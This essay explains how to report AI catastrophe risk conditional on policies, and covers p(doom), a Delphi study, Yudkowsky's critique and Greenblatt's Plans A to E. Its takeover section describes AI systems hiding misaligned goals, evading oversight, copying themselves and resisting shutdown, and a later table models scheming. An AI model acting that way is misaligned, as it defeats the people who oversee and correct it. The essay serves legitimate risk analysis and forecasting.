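# Reporting AI catastrophe risk conditional on policies and development paths

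## What a conditional risk figure says and how it relates to a single number

Many researchers, company heads and forecasters think that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could cause a catastrophe, possibly even human extinction. Some estimate the probability of this, usually as a single number called p(doom), short for "probability of doom". This number is unconditional, which means it averages over every policy that governments might adopt and every way that companies might develop the technology, giving more weight to those the speaker thinks are more likely. A conditional risk figure is the estimated probability of a catastrophe if governments and companies follow one named policy or development path, such as an unrestrained race or a two-year pause under a treaty. Someone who reports risk conditionally gives several of these figures, each labeled with its policy or path.

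Published p(doom) figures vary widely. Scribner (2026), in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, lists about 20% from Elon Musk, 10–25% from Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, and 10–20% from the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who calls such numbers gut feeling. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, wrote in 2026 that the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade is above 10%. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, discusses that statement alongside the work of Philip Tetlock, who studies forecasting and says any forecast should have a measurable outcome and a deadline. Hubinger's forecast has both, but it doesn't specify a policy, so a reader cannot tell how much of that risk comes from futures in which companies race and how much from futures in which governments restrain them.

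*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) is an example of a conditional report. It describes a Delphi study from late 2025, in which 272 AI experts answered anonymously, read one another's reasons and could then revise their answers. The experts judged 24 kinds of AI risk under two scenarios. In "business as usual", organisations and governments "continue their existing practices but do not implement additional AI-specific risk mitigations". In "pragmatic mitigations", they "make pragmatic and cost-effective efforts to address risks from AI". For AI systems with dangerous capabilities, the experts' average probability of catastrophic harm by late 2030 was 21.5% under business as usual and 12% with the mitigations.

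Each of those descriptions is a condition, meaning the policy or path that a conditional figure assumes. Business as usual is also a condition. It is the path that forecasters assume if nobody adopts a new policy, and its contents need stating too. For example, "existing practices" could include or exclude a law that a parliament has passed but that is not yet in force.

The remaining term, plan odds, is the probability that a given policy or path is the one that happens. Saeri and colleagues published their two sets of figures without plan odds. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, gave both plan odds and a conditional risk figure for one path in an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026). The path is Plan A, a verified deal between the United States and China to slow AI development. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, the scenario that sets out the plan,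 describes itself as "a recommendation, not a prediction". Kokotajlo's team gives Plan A or something like it a 5–20% chance of happening, and Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15% even if it does.

### Takeover, takeoff and lead time

Three ideas recur in conditional estimates, because they largely determine why risk would differ from one path to another.

In a misaligned takeover, AI systems with goals their developers did not intend seize control from humans. Developers train modern AI systems rather than writing their goals directly, and training can produce goals nobody chose. Kokotajlo worries that a capable system might recognise this mismatch and hide it until it no longer needed to, so ordinary testing would miss the problem. According to Scribner, such a system could then evade oversight, copy itself and resist shutdown. Catastrophe could also come from misuse,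 in which the humans directing the AI intend the harm. A takeover need not kill everyone, so the probability of takeover and the probability of extinction are separate numbers, even when the same person estimates both.

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from automating AI research to far exceeding human ability. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) divides the path to that point into stages. The first milestone is an AI that can replace a leading project's entire coding staff. The next is an AI that also matches the best human researcher at choosing and interpreting experiments, which makes human AI researchers obsolete. From then on, AI systems improve AI systems. The last milestone is superintelligence, which the model defines as an AI that is twice as far above the best humans as they are above the median professional at virtually all cognitive tasks.

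The speed of takeoff depends on whether AI researchers get better at picking experiments faster than useful ideas get harder to find. If they do, each doubling of capability arrives sooner than the last. Runs of the model range from a takeoff that lasts a few months to one that stalls until more computing power arrives. One of the model's builders gave a 30% chance that getting from automated coding to superintelligence takes under a year, and a 60% chance that it takes under three. In July 2026, Kokotajlo's median estimate for the full automation of AI research was the end of 2028. Speed matters for risk because people have to find and repair failures during takeoff, and Kokotajlo thinks a few months would probably be too little time.

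Lead time is how far a developer or country is ahead of its nearest rival, which affects how long it can slow down before the rival overtakes it. That period can differ from the lead itself, since a rival that moves more slowly than the leader did takes longer to close the gap. In the mathematical model of *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), the follower starts six months behind, and a leader that pauses alone can do so for 12 months before it is overtaken. A developer with no lead can slow down safely only if its rivals do too.

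### From several numbers to one

A rule from elementary probability theory, the law of total probability, connects the two ways of reporting:

P(catastrophe) = Σ P(path) × P(catastrophe | path)

The term on the left is the unconditional figure. P(path) is the plan odds for one path. The vertical bar means "given", so P(catastrophe | path) is the conditional risk figure for that path. Σ means that the products of these two numbers are added up over every path. For example, Kokotajlo's odds of 5–20% for one path, multiplied by a risk of 15% on that path, contribute 0.75 to 3 percentage points to the unconditional figure. The rest of that figure has to come from the other paths.

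The rule holds only if the paths exclude one another and cover every possibility, so that their odds add up to 100%. "A pause" and "a strict safety plan at one company" don't meet this condition, because both could happen. A forecaster would have to split them into a pause with the plan, a pause without it, the plan alone, and neither. The rule also doesn't produce estimates. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) gives the same caution about its own risk formulas, which are true whatever numbers go in, so someone still has to judge the numbers.

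Suppose there are only two paths, a race and a pause. Ana and Ben both say their p(doom) is 40%, and both give the pause a 25% chance.

| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a race | 75% | 75% |
| Chance of a pause | 25% | 25% |
| Risk given a race | 50% | 42% |
| Risk given a pause | 10% | 34% |
| Unconditional figure | 40% | 40% |
| Difference the pause makes | 40 points | 8 points |

Ana's total is 0.75 × 50% + 0.25 × 10%, or 40%, and Ben's is 0.75 × 42% + 0.25 × 34%, also 40%. But Ana thinks a pause would remove four fifths of the danger of a race, while Ben thinks it would remove less than a fifth. If the political outlook changed and both raised the odds of a pause to 50%, Ana's total would drop to 30% and Ben's to 38%, although neither would have learned anything new about AI.

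People can also agree on the conditional figures and still report different values of p(doom). A third person, Carla, gives the same conditional figures as Ana, 50% and 10%, but thinks a pause has a 75% chance. Carla's p(doom) is 20%, half of Ana's, entirely because they disagree about what governments will do.

A reader can therefore calculate the single number from the conditional figures and the plan odds, but can't recover the conditional figures from the single number, even with the plan odds. If Ana says 40% and puts the odds of a pause at 25%, a listener who knows both can conclude only that 0.75 times the race risk plus 0.25 times the pause risk equals 40%. A race risk of 50% and a pause risk of 10% fit that equation, but so do 40% and 40%, where pausing makes no difference, and 30% and 70%, where pausing greatly increases the risk. The race risk could be anywhere from 20% to just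 over 53%. A listener who doesn't know the plan odds can infer even less, and the problem grows with the number of paths. With five paths, the single number combines five conditional figures and four independent odds (the fifth follows from the rest).

Conditional figures do not give the single number either, unless the probability of each plan is also known. They do limit it if they cover every possible future, because a weighted average lies between its lowest and highest components. If the two scenarios in the Delphi study were the only possible futures, the experts' figures would put the unconditional risk from dangerous capabilities between 12% and 21.5%. But governments could also do less than they do today, or far more than the cost-effective minimum, so the risk could fall outside that range.

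The word "given" is still ambiguous. A forecaster can read "if a pause happens" as an observed condition, learning that a pause happened and taking into account what this reveals about the world, or as an imposed condition, where a pause is brought about without changing the causes that precede it. The law of total probability uses observed conditions, while a claim about what a pause would achieve uses imposed ones. The table can therefore serve both purposes only if Ana and Ben would each give the same figures under both readings.

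### What a complete condition states

The condition "if there is a pause" leaves most of the scenario unspecified, and two forecasters may fill it in differently. To make clear what a figure refers to, its author has to specify the following.

- Who acts. It could be one company, every company in one country, the United States and China together, or all countries that control large AI projects or part of the chip supply. A company that stops alone has only its lead time to spend.
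- What they do. A pause might halt all large training runs, or forbid only the automated research that drives a takeoff. Plan A is of the second sort and lets AI research continue at a more ordinary pace. Saeri and colleagues kept "pragmatic mitigations" brief on purpose, since a detail such as a percentage of GDP might have anchored the experts on a number with no clear meaning. They accept the price, which is that different experts may have imagined different packages of policy.
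- When it starts. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models a 12-month pause whose effect on the probability of catastrophe changes with the month in which it begins.
- How long it lasts. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, lengthening a pause that both sides honour from 24 to 36 months lowers the modelled risk from 6.7% to 2.3%.
- How well the parties comply. A figure that assumes perfect compliance differs from one that allows for cheating. Kokotajlo's case for Plan A leans on the claim that about 99% of the computing power relevant to AI sits in large data centres that governments can declare and inspect, and that a secret project on smuggled chips could not keep up.
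- What follows when the policy ends. The world's stock of AI chips keeps growing during a pause. If a deal collapsed, Kokotajlo says, the renewed race could run on ten or even a hundred times the computing power and go faster than the race the deal prevented. Plan A therefore provides for destroying the data centres built since the deal if it breaks down. A pause that includes this provision and one that lacks it are different conditions, even if they look identical while they last.
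- Which outcome counts. By "doom" some people mean extinction, others the collapse of civilisation or a loss of human control. The Delphi study's threshold for catastrophe was far lower: more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to things like democracy. Saeri and colleagues point to forecasting tournaments that used stricter definitions, one of them 800 million deaths, and arrived at 0.01–0.35% by 2030. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* treats a catastrophe and the permanent ruin that may follow it as separate events, because humanity might recover from the first, and might also suffer the second by a gradual route with no catastrophe of the specified kind.
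- By what date. Harford describes a project in which AI forecasters put the chance of AI killing about a billion people below 0.5% by 2030 and below 5% by 2050. The deadline matters especially for a pause, which could push a catastrophe past the cut-off without preventing it. A figure with a near deadline would count that delay as safety.

The following invented condition covers all of this. From January 2028, the United States and China halt every AI training run above an agreed size for 24 months. Inspectors monitor all large data centres, and neither side runs a secret project big enough to matter. Afterwards, both governments let training resume under a joint limit on its pace. The figure is the probability of a misaligned takeover by the end of 2045 under this condition.

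Such precision requires more arithmetic. Ana's 25% was for a pause of any kind, and this one accounts for only a small part of it. To get back to 40%, she would have to divide the 25% among long and short pauses, joint and one-sided ones, and ones that hold or collapse, and then estimate a risk for each.

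## Yudkowsky's proposal to replace p(doom) with questions about policy

People who estimate the risk in public rarely state a condition in this much detail, and often they state none. In October, Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist at the UK AI Security Institute, put the chance that everyone dies because of smarter-than-human AI at about 50% in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (2026). Irving claims no precision for the number, which reflects unsettled basic disputes about AI. The sentence that gives the estimate names no policy, but Irving also writes that what people do over the next two to ten years will decide the outcome, and that the time to pause AI development is now. So the 50% is probably unconditional, covering futures with and without a pause. A single number like this doesn't show how much a pause would help.

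The mathematician Timothy Gowers mentions that some circles don't consider it extreme to believe there is a 30% chance that AI kills everyone within five years (Gowers, 2026, *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*). Like Evan Hubinger's figure, this estimate specifies an outcome and a deadline but no policy.

Paul Christiano said more about how the risk depends on policy in November 2026. Christiano heads the Alignment Research Center, helped invent the technique of training AI on human feedback, and joined the OpenAI Foundation's board in September. Wells (2026), in *Driverless*, reports that he began his Hinton Lectures in Toronto by claiming there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". By takeover he meant that AI systems pursuing their own goals would be in control, and that even Donald Trump could no more stop them than a private citizen could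 stop the US military. He attached no number or condition to this claim, but he then said that if development continues as rapidly as possible, a takeover within three years is "something like a coin flip". He hopes the true risk is lower, because governments may sharply slow development, though he expects it to remain "exceptionally high" even then.

A few days later, Christiano told Patel in *Paul Christiano* (2026) that the risk of a takeover over the next year was closer to 10% than 1%. If developers proceed at full speed, without precautions that would slow them down much, he thinks the risk is significantly more than 10%. The first figure therefore seems to allow for some chance of a slowdown, which the second excludes.

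In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe (extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's prospects) in the next hundred years at about one in six. For unaligned AI alone, the figure was one in ten. These estimates already allow for the efforts people will probably make as the dangers grow. Ord's estimates would have been substantially higher if they had assumed that concern and spending stayed where they were, but Ord thought that they would then overstate the chance of a catastrophe actually happening.

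Ord also gave a rough figure for business as usual. He compared humanity's course to Russian roulette with two bullets in the gun, one of which people will probably remove before anyone pulls the trigger. With six chambers, the risk is one in three under business as usual and one in six with the expected response. The comparison covers all threats together, so it doesn't show how much his one in ten estimate for AI depends on that response.

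### Yudkowsky's five objections

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about the dangers of AI for more than two decades, wants people to stop exchanging p(doom) figures. A forum post, *Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"*, reproduces his thread and a long discussion of it. The poster was surprised by the complaint, having assumed that Yudkowsky more or less coined the concept. Yudkowsky says he spent twenty years telling people to stop sharing made-up "AI timelines", their guesses about when advanced AI will arrive. He says that just as they seemed to be listening, they took up p(doom), which he thinks fills the same psychological role.

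The first of Yudkowsky's five objections to p(doom) is that people should want "action-conditional doom", another name for a conditional risk figure. He doesn't elaborate, but an example from Gowers shows why someone deciding what to do would want one. Jacob Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal in 2026 and then left research mathematics for AI safety, believes that mathematicians should help even if a treaty would do far more. If their work cut the probability of extinction by 0.1 percentage points, the expected number of lives saved would be over eight million, or a thousandth of the world's population. The result is the same whether the risk falls from 50% to 49.9% or from 5% to 4.9%. The decision depends on the difference between the risk with the work and the risk without it, which a single p(doom) doesn't provide.

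Yudkowsky also objects that people with the same number may have very different models of what will happen, as Ana and Ben did. A commenter on the thread compares this to two people at a party who each tell the other the average of some set of numbers. Before the exchange, they at least know that they know nothing about each other's views. After both say "seven", they conclude that they agree, although their sets may have nothing in common.

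His next objection concerns the way people hold such beliefs. Yudkowsky describes them as "pretty rough log-odds". The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, and log-odds are the logarithm of that ratio:

log-odds = log₂(p / (1 − p))

On a base-2 log-odds scale, 50% is 0, 90% is about 3.2, 99% is about 6.6 and 99.9% is about 10. Someone whose intuition is accurate only to within three or four units can't honestly choose between 90% and 99%. Yudkowsky thinks forcing intuitions into numerical probabilities may harm one's own mind, so he avoids doing it. In a 2008 essay, he advised against making up numerical probabilities by non-numerical methods. One commenter, who has never seen him defend this position at length, thinks numbers have an obvious advantage because they are clear and people can check them against one another for consistency.

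The two remaining objections are about the people who give the numbers. First, most of them have no training in calibration, the skill of assigning probabilities so that, for example, about 70% of the events they rate at 70% happen. Even experts' numbers can vary widely. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) quotes Geoffrey Hinton saying that he would tell governments there is a 10% chance of AI wiping out humanity within 20 years, and on another occasion that the existential threat is above 50%. Second, Yudkowsky complains that people treat p(doom) like an astrological sign, as part of their identity, which makes it harder to think calmly about the facts. One commenter has seen people with high estimates recommend ignoring anyone with a low one, and vice versa.

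Replacing p(doom) with conditional risk figures would address only some of these complaints. It would give people the action-conditional numbers that Yudkowsky says they should want, and it would distinguish between people like Ana and Ben. But a speaker with rough intuitions and no training in calibration would have to produce several numbers instead of one, and people could use "90% if we race" as a badge just as easily. This may be why Yudkowsky instead proposes a question that doesn't call for a probability: "What is the minimum necessary and sufficient policy that you think would prevent extinction?"

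*The Problem*, which Yudkowsky co-wrote with Bensinger and others, gives an answer of this kind. It argues that human extinction is the expected outcome if researchers build superintelligence with anything like today's understanding and methods, and that a sufficiently aggressive policy response can avert it. Both claims are conditional, and it gives no probability for either.

### What the question leaves open

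The commenter 1a3orn agrees that p(doom) has many problems but doubts that Yudkowsky's question would be better, and asks whose policy it means. The policy could be a UN treaty, a set of US regulations, an agreement that certain nations enforce, or even a plan that somehow appears in the minds of the top 20 people at each of the top 20 AI labs. If every lab leader shared a plan, it might involve little more than stopping at agreed danger signs, whereas US regulators would also have to worry about developers abroad. Two people who agree completely about AI could therefore name different policies because they pictured different actors. Conditional risk estimates have the same weakness when their conditions leave out who acts.

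1a3orn also asks why there should be a single policy that is both necessary and sufficient. A policy is sufficient if adopting it would prevent extinction, and necessary if nothing would prevent extinction without it. If a chip treaty and a licensing law would work only in combination, the package of both is necessary and sufficient, and another commenter points out that a package still counts as one policy. But if either would work alone, neither is necessary, and the only correct answer is "the treaty or the law". A further commenter notes that someone who believes in 13 different solutions would have to answer with a list of 13 items joined by "or". That commenter would instead ask for "a minimal sufficient policy", meaning one that works but would fail if any part were removed. There could be several, and a respondent would need to name only one.

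This repairs the logic but doesn't address 1a3orn's other worry, that the question draws attention to dramatic actions. A cheap measure that lowered the risk from 30% to 27% would never appear as an answer, because it isn't sufficient and other measures could replace it. It might still be well worth adopting, and conditional estimates of the risk with and without it would show its value.

According to 1a3orn, the question also shares a defect with p(doom), since any answer follows from the respondent's model of how AI will develop, which is what people need to discuss. One commenter's answer only partly supports this. The commenter assumes that AI can match humans in every area, that superintelligence would follow soon after, and that nobody can make superintelligence reliably safe. If getting there takes several orders of magnitude more scale than today's leading models, the minimum sufficient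 policy, in the commenter's view, is a permanent global halt, which China and the United States would enforce through a joint military treaty. If it takes less than $50 million and a few papers' worth of insights, perhaps no policy is enough.

That answer is much more informative than a percentage. It identifies the cost of training as the fact that everything else depends on, so someone who disagrees knows where to start. However, most of the information is in the assumptions, which the commenter volunteered and Yudkowsky hadn't asked for. Another commenter reports a similar benefit from talking about policy in an argument over free speech. The two sides made no progress on the value itself, but they quickly agreed once they discussed particular mechanisms for social media.

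### How much risk counts as prevention

Several commenters think the word "prevent" implies an unstated probability threshold. Under any policy there is some probability of extinction, so one of them asks whether Yudkowsky wants a policy that brings it down to 50%, 10%, 1% or zero. Another person remembers Yudkowsky saying that he would take any solution that brought the chance of doom to 50% or less, but couldn't find the source. Another suggests that the risk from AI should be no higher than the background risk of nuclear war. Another would count a policy as sufficient if, once it was in place, preventing extinction from AI was no longer civilisation's top priority or close to it.

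The choice of tolerable risk changes the answer. In the example from the previous section, Ana put the risk at 50% in a race and 10% with a pause, while Ben put it at 42% and 34%. If the tolerable level is 45%, Ana's minimum policy is a pause and Ben requires no policy. If it is 20%, Ana's is still a pause, but Ben needs something stricter. So Ben appears more relaxed than Ana or more demanding, depending on a threshold that isn't part of the question.

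Once someone supplies a threshold, Yudkowsky's question turns out to be a conditional risk figure read backwards. The usual form starts with a policy and asks for the risk. His starts with a tolerable risk, t, and asks for the least demanding policy x that satisfies

P(extinction | x) ≤ t

Someone who gives conditional figures for a range of policies has therefore answered Yudkowsky's question for every value of t, whereas naming one minimum policy only shows which policies meet a single threshold.

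One commenter finds this objection unhelpfully intellectual. If someone asks what it would take to fix a door, the commenter says, "replace the broken hinge" is a good answer, and it would be tiresome to reply that a new hinge only has a certain probability of fixing the door. In the commenter's view, the aim is to work out what is broken, and probabilities can get in the way. Someone replies that fixing doors is vastly easier than predicting the future. They imagine asking in 1875, 1920, 1945 or 2025 what minimum policy would prevent Germany from invading France in the next 50 years. They argue that no policy in 1920 could guarantee this, and that it would have been more useful to ask which policies best supported peace, and how.

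The comparison with a door works only for people who think they know what the outcome depends on. Someone who is sure that superintelligence built with current methods would kill everyone, and that a halt would stop anyone from building it, loses little by treating prevention as a yes-or-no question. For anyone less sure of either, the probability is a large part of the answer. The question is also awkward for people who think AI might protect humanity from other dangers. One commenter suggests asking instead which AI policy would most reduce existential risk of every kind, and notes that some people would answer that we should do nothing, or even speed AI up.

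### Conditions that will not come true

*Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"* argues that people should at least separate the chance of doom if humanity builds superintelligence soon, "under present conditions using present techniques", from the chance of doom all things considered. A commenter objects that developers will use whatever techniques exist when they build superintelligence, not present ones, so the first number could drastically overestimate the danger.

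Christiano's view of the technical problem suggests that holding techniques fixed could change a forecast considerably. As Patel summarises it, no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence, and the hope is that AI systems will find a solution during the rapid takeoff itself. A forecaster who holds techniques fixed leaves out that possibility, along with more ordinary progress such as the better methods of grading AI behaviour that Christiano expects to help for the next few generations of models.

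A risk estimate that assumes present safety techniques is still useful for measuring how far safety research has to go. But no government can choose present techniques as a policy for 2030, so the estimate doesn't belong in a comparison of policies. An estimate meant for that comparison could instead assume that safety research continues at its current pace and that companies apply its findings. The forecaster would then have to judge how good the new techniques will be, which is harder, but the estimate would describe a future that could happen.

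The same commenter also predicts that people will keep mistaking others' conditional figures for forecasts for the current trajectory. The two numbers are close for some people but extremely different for others.

Press reports of Christiano's lectures in November 2026 made this mistake by leading with claims about risk that weren't tied to any policy. *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be "Dead or Enslaved"* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes Christiano's coin-flip odds along with their condition, that developers build AI "along the most rapid trajectory". But it opens by saying that a coin toss "may be the best odds we get" of averting a takeover over the next year or so. Christiano had given those odds for the most dangerous path, and over three years. *AI accident is most likely reason you will die* (Gibbs, 2026) leads with Christiano's remark, which he also hadn't tied to a policy, that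 an AI accident is the most likely cause of death for most people in the room.

Other writers kept the condition. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, leads with the figure that covers all paths, then separately gives the higher risk if developers race ahead without precautions. So writers can avoid the confusion, though it is easy to drop a condition when writing a headline.

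### Figures that depend on the facts as well as the policy

One commenter mostly wants the probability of a bad outcome given the hidden facts about misalignment and the strategy people use against it. This commenter is always asking whether to work on futures that resemble Plan A or Plan D, two of the researcher Ryan Greenblatt's plans for different levels of political will. Another comment in the thread lists some of the facts and circumstances that matter, including whether scheming arises (an AI hides its real goals until it can act on them) and whether the leading company is responsible and three years ahead.

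Some invented numbers show what this adds. Suppose there is a 40% chance that scheming arises, whichever strategy developers use.

| | Light safeguards | Strict safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of takeover if scheming arises | 60% | 20% |
| Risk of takeover if it does not | 5% | 4% |
| Risk of takeover overall | 27% | 10.4% |

The bottom row gives the ordinary conditional risk for each policy. For light safeguards, this is 0.4 × 60% + 0.6 × 5%, or 27%. These figures show that strict safeguards are worth having, and the rows above show why. Strict safeguards reduce risk by 40 percentage points if scheming arises and by one point if it doesn't. A researcher would conclude that finding out whether scheming arises is very valuable, and that strict safeguards should concentrate on catching it. Two people could agree on the bottom row and still disagree about these conclusions, just as two people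 with the same p(doom) can disagree about a pause.

Conditioning on both policies and facts requires many estimates. Five policies and four possible states of the facts require 20 conditional figures, plus the probability of each state under each policy, since a good policy might also make scheming less likely to arise. That level of detail suits researchers choosing projects, but a legislator or newspaper reader can probably use at most one figure per policy.

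### Whether reporting by policy is more honest

The post's author distinguishes how hard it is to get through the arrival of superintelligence from how competently humanity will go about it. The argument that conditional figures are more honest starts from this distinction. A p(doom) combines the two, so a speaker who is hopeful only about governments can sound calm about the technology. Ord's one in ten, seen without the explanation, looks like a judgement about how dangerous AI is. But it depends on the assumption that people will take the danger seriously, which becomes a little less true if readers relax on seeing the number.

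Separating the questions also makes people's estimates less likely to depend on mood. The post's author worries that p(doom) otherwise reflects which camp a person feels close to. In 2021, Rob Bensinger, who co-wrote *The Problem*, sent a survey with a similar separation to about 117 people working on long-term AI risk. He asked how likely the future was to lose most of its value because humanity did too little technical safety research, and how likely it was to do so because AI systems didn't do what the people deploying them intended. Someone whose first answer is much lower than their second thinks a good part of the danger would remain even if researchers did enough.

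But conditional figures let speakers mislead in a different way, by leaving out how likely they think the condition is. A company could announce that the risk is 2% if every developer adopts its safeguards, without mentioning that it expects most of them to refuse. A campaigner could say the risk is 90% if the race continues, without mentioning that they think it will probably end. Both might sincerely believe their figures, but they would still give the audience a false picture. They would also be hard to prove wrong, because a figure for a path that nobody takes can't be checked against what happens.

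Christiano's three-year figures leave out the odds of government braking, which can greatly change the overall risk, although nothing suggests that he omitted them to mislead. He put the risk under the fastest development at a coin flip (50%) and said only that the risk with braking would be lower but exceptionally high. Suppose that braking would reduce it to 20%. The overall risk is then 42.5% if the chance of braking is 25%, and 27.5% if the chance is 75%. A voter deciding whether to support braking needs the 50% and the 20%, but someone who can't affect the policy and only wants to know what to expect needs the overall risk, which can't be calculated without the odds of braking.

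Some people who prefer conditional figures still want an unconditional estimate. One commenter calls "What's your P(AI takeover)" a totally reasonable question and thinks it would be crazy to discuss the risk of takeover without ever giving a bottom-line estimate. Yudkowsky leaves some room for such an estimate. He writes that the underlying factual questions ought to add up, "finally and at the very end", to a guess about how things will go, so part of his complaint is that people begin with the guess.

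Another reason to state the level of risk is that people deciding how much to sacrifice for better odds of survival need to know roughly what the odds are now. In the thread, a commenter called Orthonormal traces the habit of stating p(doom) to Yudkowsky's essay *Death with Dignity*, which discussed humanity's chances in terms of remote log-odds. Yudkowsky answers that the essay was about fighting for changes in log-odds and never gave an absolute number. A change in log-odds compares the world with an action to the world without it, so it is conditional in the way he recommends. But how much the same change is worth can depend heavily on the starting probability. Doubling the odds of survival raises a 1% chance to about 2%, and a 50% chance to about 67%.

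Reporting an overall probability also allows the consistency check that one of Yudkowsky's critics wanted. Suppose Christiano's overall risk for one year is exactly 10%, and his "significantly more" at full speed means 20%. Then the chance of full speed can be at most 50%, because 0.5 × 20% accounts for all of the 10%. If full speed were 90% likely, the overall risk would be at least 18%. So anyone who accepts Christiano's figure for full speed but doubts that developers will slow down should report a higher total than he does. Mowshowitz (2026) does something close to this in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*. He puts the risk for the year at more than 10% if developers don't slow down significantly, and adds that "it seems likely that we will not".

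Some researchers still prefer not to give a p(doom). Neel Nanda, an AI safety researcher quoted in the post, declined to give an interviewer one because he had little confidence in his answer and thought that routinely asking people for improvised figures makes those figures seem more important than they are. This is a good reason to refuse a precise figure, but a weaker reason to refuse a rough one. The post's author recommends giving a numerical range, because people mean different things by words like "very unlikely", and making it no narrower than the speaker's calibration justifies. Christiano's estimate of "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk" is very rough, but it still rules out a great deal.

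Estimates of which policy will be followed can be equally rough. Gibbs reports that when Christiano joined the OpenAI board, he wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control to an acceptable level. A listener can learn from this which path he thought the industry was on, even though he gave no probability. A speaker who gives a risk figure for each policy and says even this much about which one to expect has disclosed most of the information in p(doom), and has also shown where it comes from.

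## Takeover risk under Plans A to E and under the plans in AI 2040

A year before Christiano's lectures, Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, published risk figures for a range of paths. *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) sorts the paths by political will, meaning how much governments and AI companies are willing to give up to reduce the danger. More political will allows more lead time for safety work.

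| Plan | Who supports safety work | What that support buys |
|---|---|---|
| A | Governments, in close international cooperation | About 10 years, with heavy investment in safety and a slow, controlled takeoff |
| B | The US government | 1–3 years for concentrated safety work |
| C | The leading AI company | 2–9 months, then a quick handoff to AI systems |
| D | A small team inside a company | A limited amount of computing power for reducing risk |
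| E | Almost nobody | Almost nothing |

In a handoff, people let AI systems take over safety research and, eventually, most other important work. Greenblatt expects a Plan C handoff to be "janky" because the company would have only months to prepare it.

The estimated risk of takeover rises from 7% under Plan A to 75% under Plan E. In 2026, as a co-author of *AI 2040*, Greenblatt estimated the risk at about 20% under a Plan C and 45% under a Plan D, according to *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026). However, *AI 2040* defines the plan letters somewhat differently.

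Greenblatt concludes that most effort should go into Plans C and D, and that the staff and leaders of AI companies matter a great deal. This conclusion depends on how likely each plan is as well as how risky it is. *AI 2040* gives its version of Plan A a 3–15% chance of happening. Even at 15%, a plan with a 7% takeover risk adds only about one percentage point to the overall chance of takeover, and that point is the most that safety research for that future could remove. Greenblatt's 2026 odds for Plan D are 28%, so its 45% takeover risk adds almost 13 points. Plan E is more dangerous still, but hardly anyone would use the research under that plan, so Greenblatt thinks the useful work in that case is to build political will.

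The calculation is different for someone who can influence which plan happens. If the risk is 45% under Plan D and 7% under Plan A, making Plan A ten percentage points more likely and Plan D ten points less likely would lower the overall risk by 3.8 points, more than three times the reduction that perfect research for Plan A could achieve. So a researcher inside a company and a campaigner in Washington could both accept all of Greenblatt's figures and sensibly work on different plans.

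### The plans in AI 2040

*AI 2040* argues for slowing AI development through an international deal. Greenblatt is one of its six authors, and Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project led the work. In the story, an American president proposes the deal in 2029 and China accepts. Both countries declare their AI chips, admit each other's inspectors and stop training new models. By the end of the year, each is confident that the other is hiding no more than about 1% of AI computing power. Research resumes in 2030, almost all of it in public, and AI matches the best human experts in 2035. Governments then hold it at that level while researchers learn how to make it trustworthy, and cautious development towards superintelligence begins in 2040. In Axios' *First look* (2026), Larsen contrasts this pace of "maybe a decade or so" with the single year it might take under the status quo.

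Eli Lifland, another of the authors, compares this plan with its rivals in a supplement called "Comparing Possible Plans". Hamamoto gives the definitions:

- Plan A is a verified international slowdown with total research transparency, which means that developers publish nearly everything about how they train AI.
- In Plan B, the United States sabotages China's AI projects to widen its lead and spends the extra time on safety. One version includes physical attacks and another uses only cyberattacks and disruption of supply chains.
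- Plan C+ uses domestic regulation to slow American developers by at least two months, along with measures such as export controls, but no sabotage.
- In Plan C, the leading company slows down by at least a month of its own accord, without regulation.
- Plan D is a race at nearly full speed in which developers devote at least 1% of their resources to safety. Anything less is Plan E.
- Plan S halts progress at the frontier for at least a few years.

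Lifland estimated the outcomes of Plans A to D, and five of the authors gave odds that each would happen. Takeoff here means the period from an AI that automates coding to one capable of taking over.

| Plan | Length of takeoff | Chance of avoiding misaligned takeover | Chance of a great future | Authors' plan odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | About 6 years | 72% | 42% | 3–15% |
| B | About 2–3 years | 50% | 25% | 8–15% |
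| C+ | About 1.5 years | 45% | 25% | 8–25% |
| C | About 1.1 years | 40% | 20% | 10–20% |
| D | About 1 year | 25% | 10% | 25–50% |

Lifland has little confidence in the exact numbers but is confident that Plan A is substantially better than Plans B to D. The other authors' estimates support at least the comparison with a race. None of them gives Plan A less than a 70% chance of avoiding takeover, or Plan D more than a 55% chance.

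The ranking of the middle plans depends on which outcome is measured. Plan B beats Plan C+ by five points on avoiding takeover, but the two tie on the chance of a great future. A future can avoid takeover and still go badly. The takeover estimates leave out the main objection to Plan B, which is the authors' worry that sabotage could lead to war and put too much power in the hands of a president.

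The length of takeoff explains only part of the differences. Plan A's takeoff is about six times as long as Plan D's, but Lifland expects Plan A to provide 5,000 times as many researcher-years of safety work (a million against 200) and 200,000 times as much computing power for safety. Plan C's takeoff is only about a month longer than Plan D's, yet its chance of avoiding takeover is 15 percentage points higher. Some of that difference could come from how the company spends its resources, and some could arise because a company that gives up part of its lead is probably more careful in other ways. If so, a regulator who forced a reckless company to wait a month might reduce the risk by much less than 15 points.

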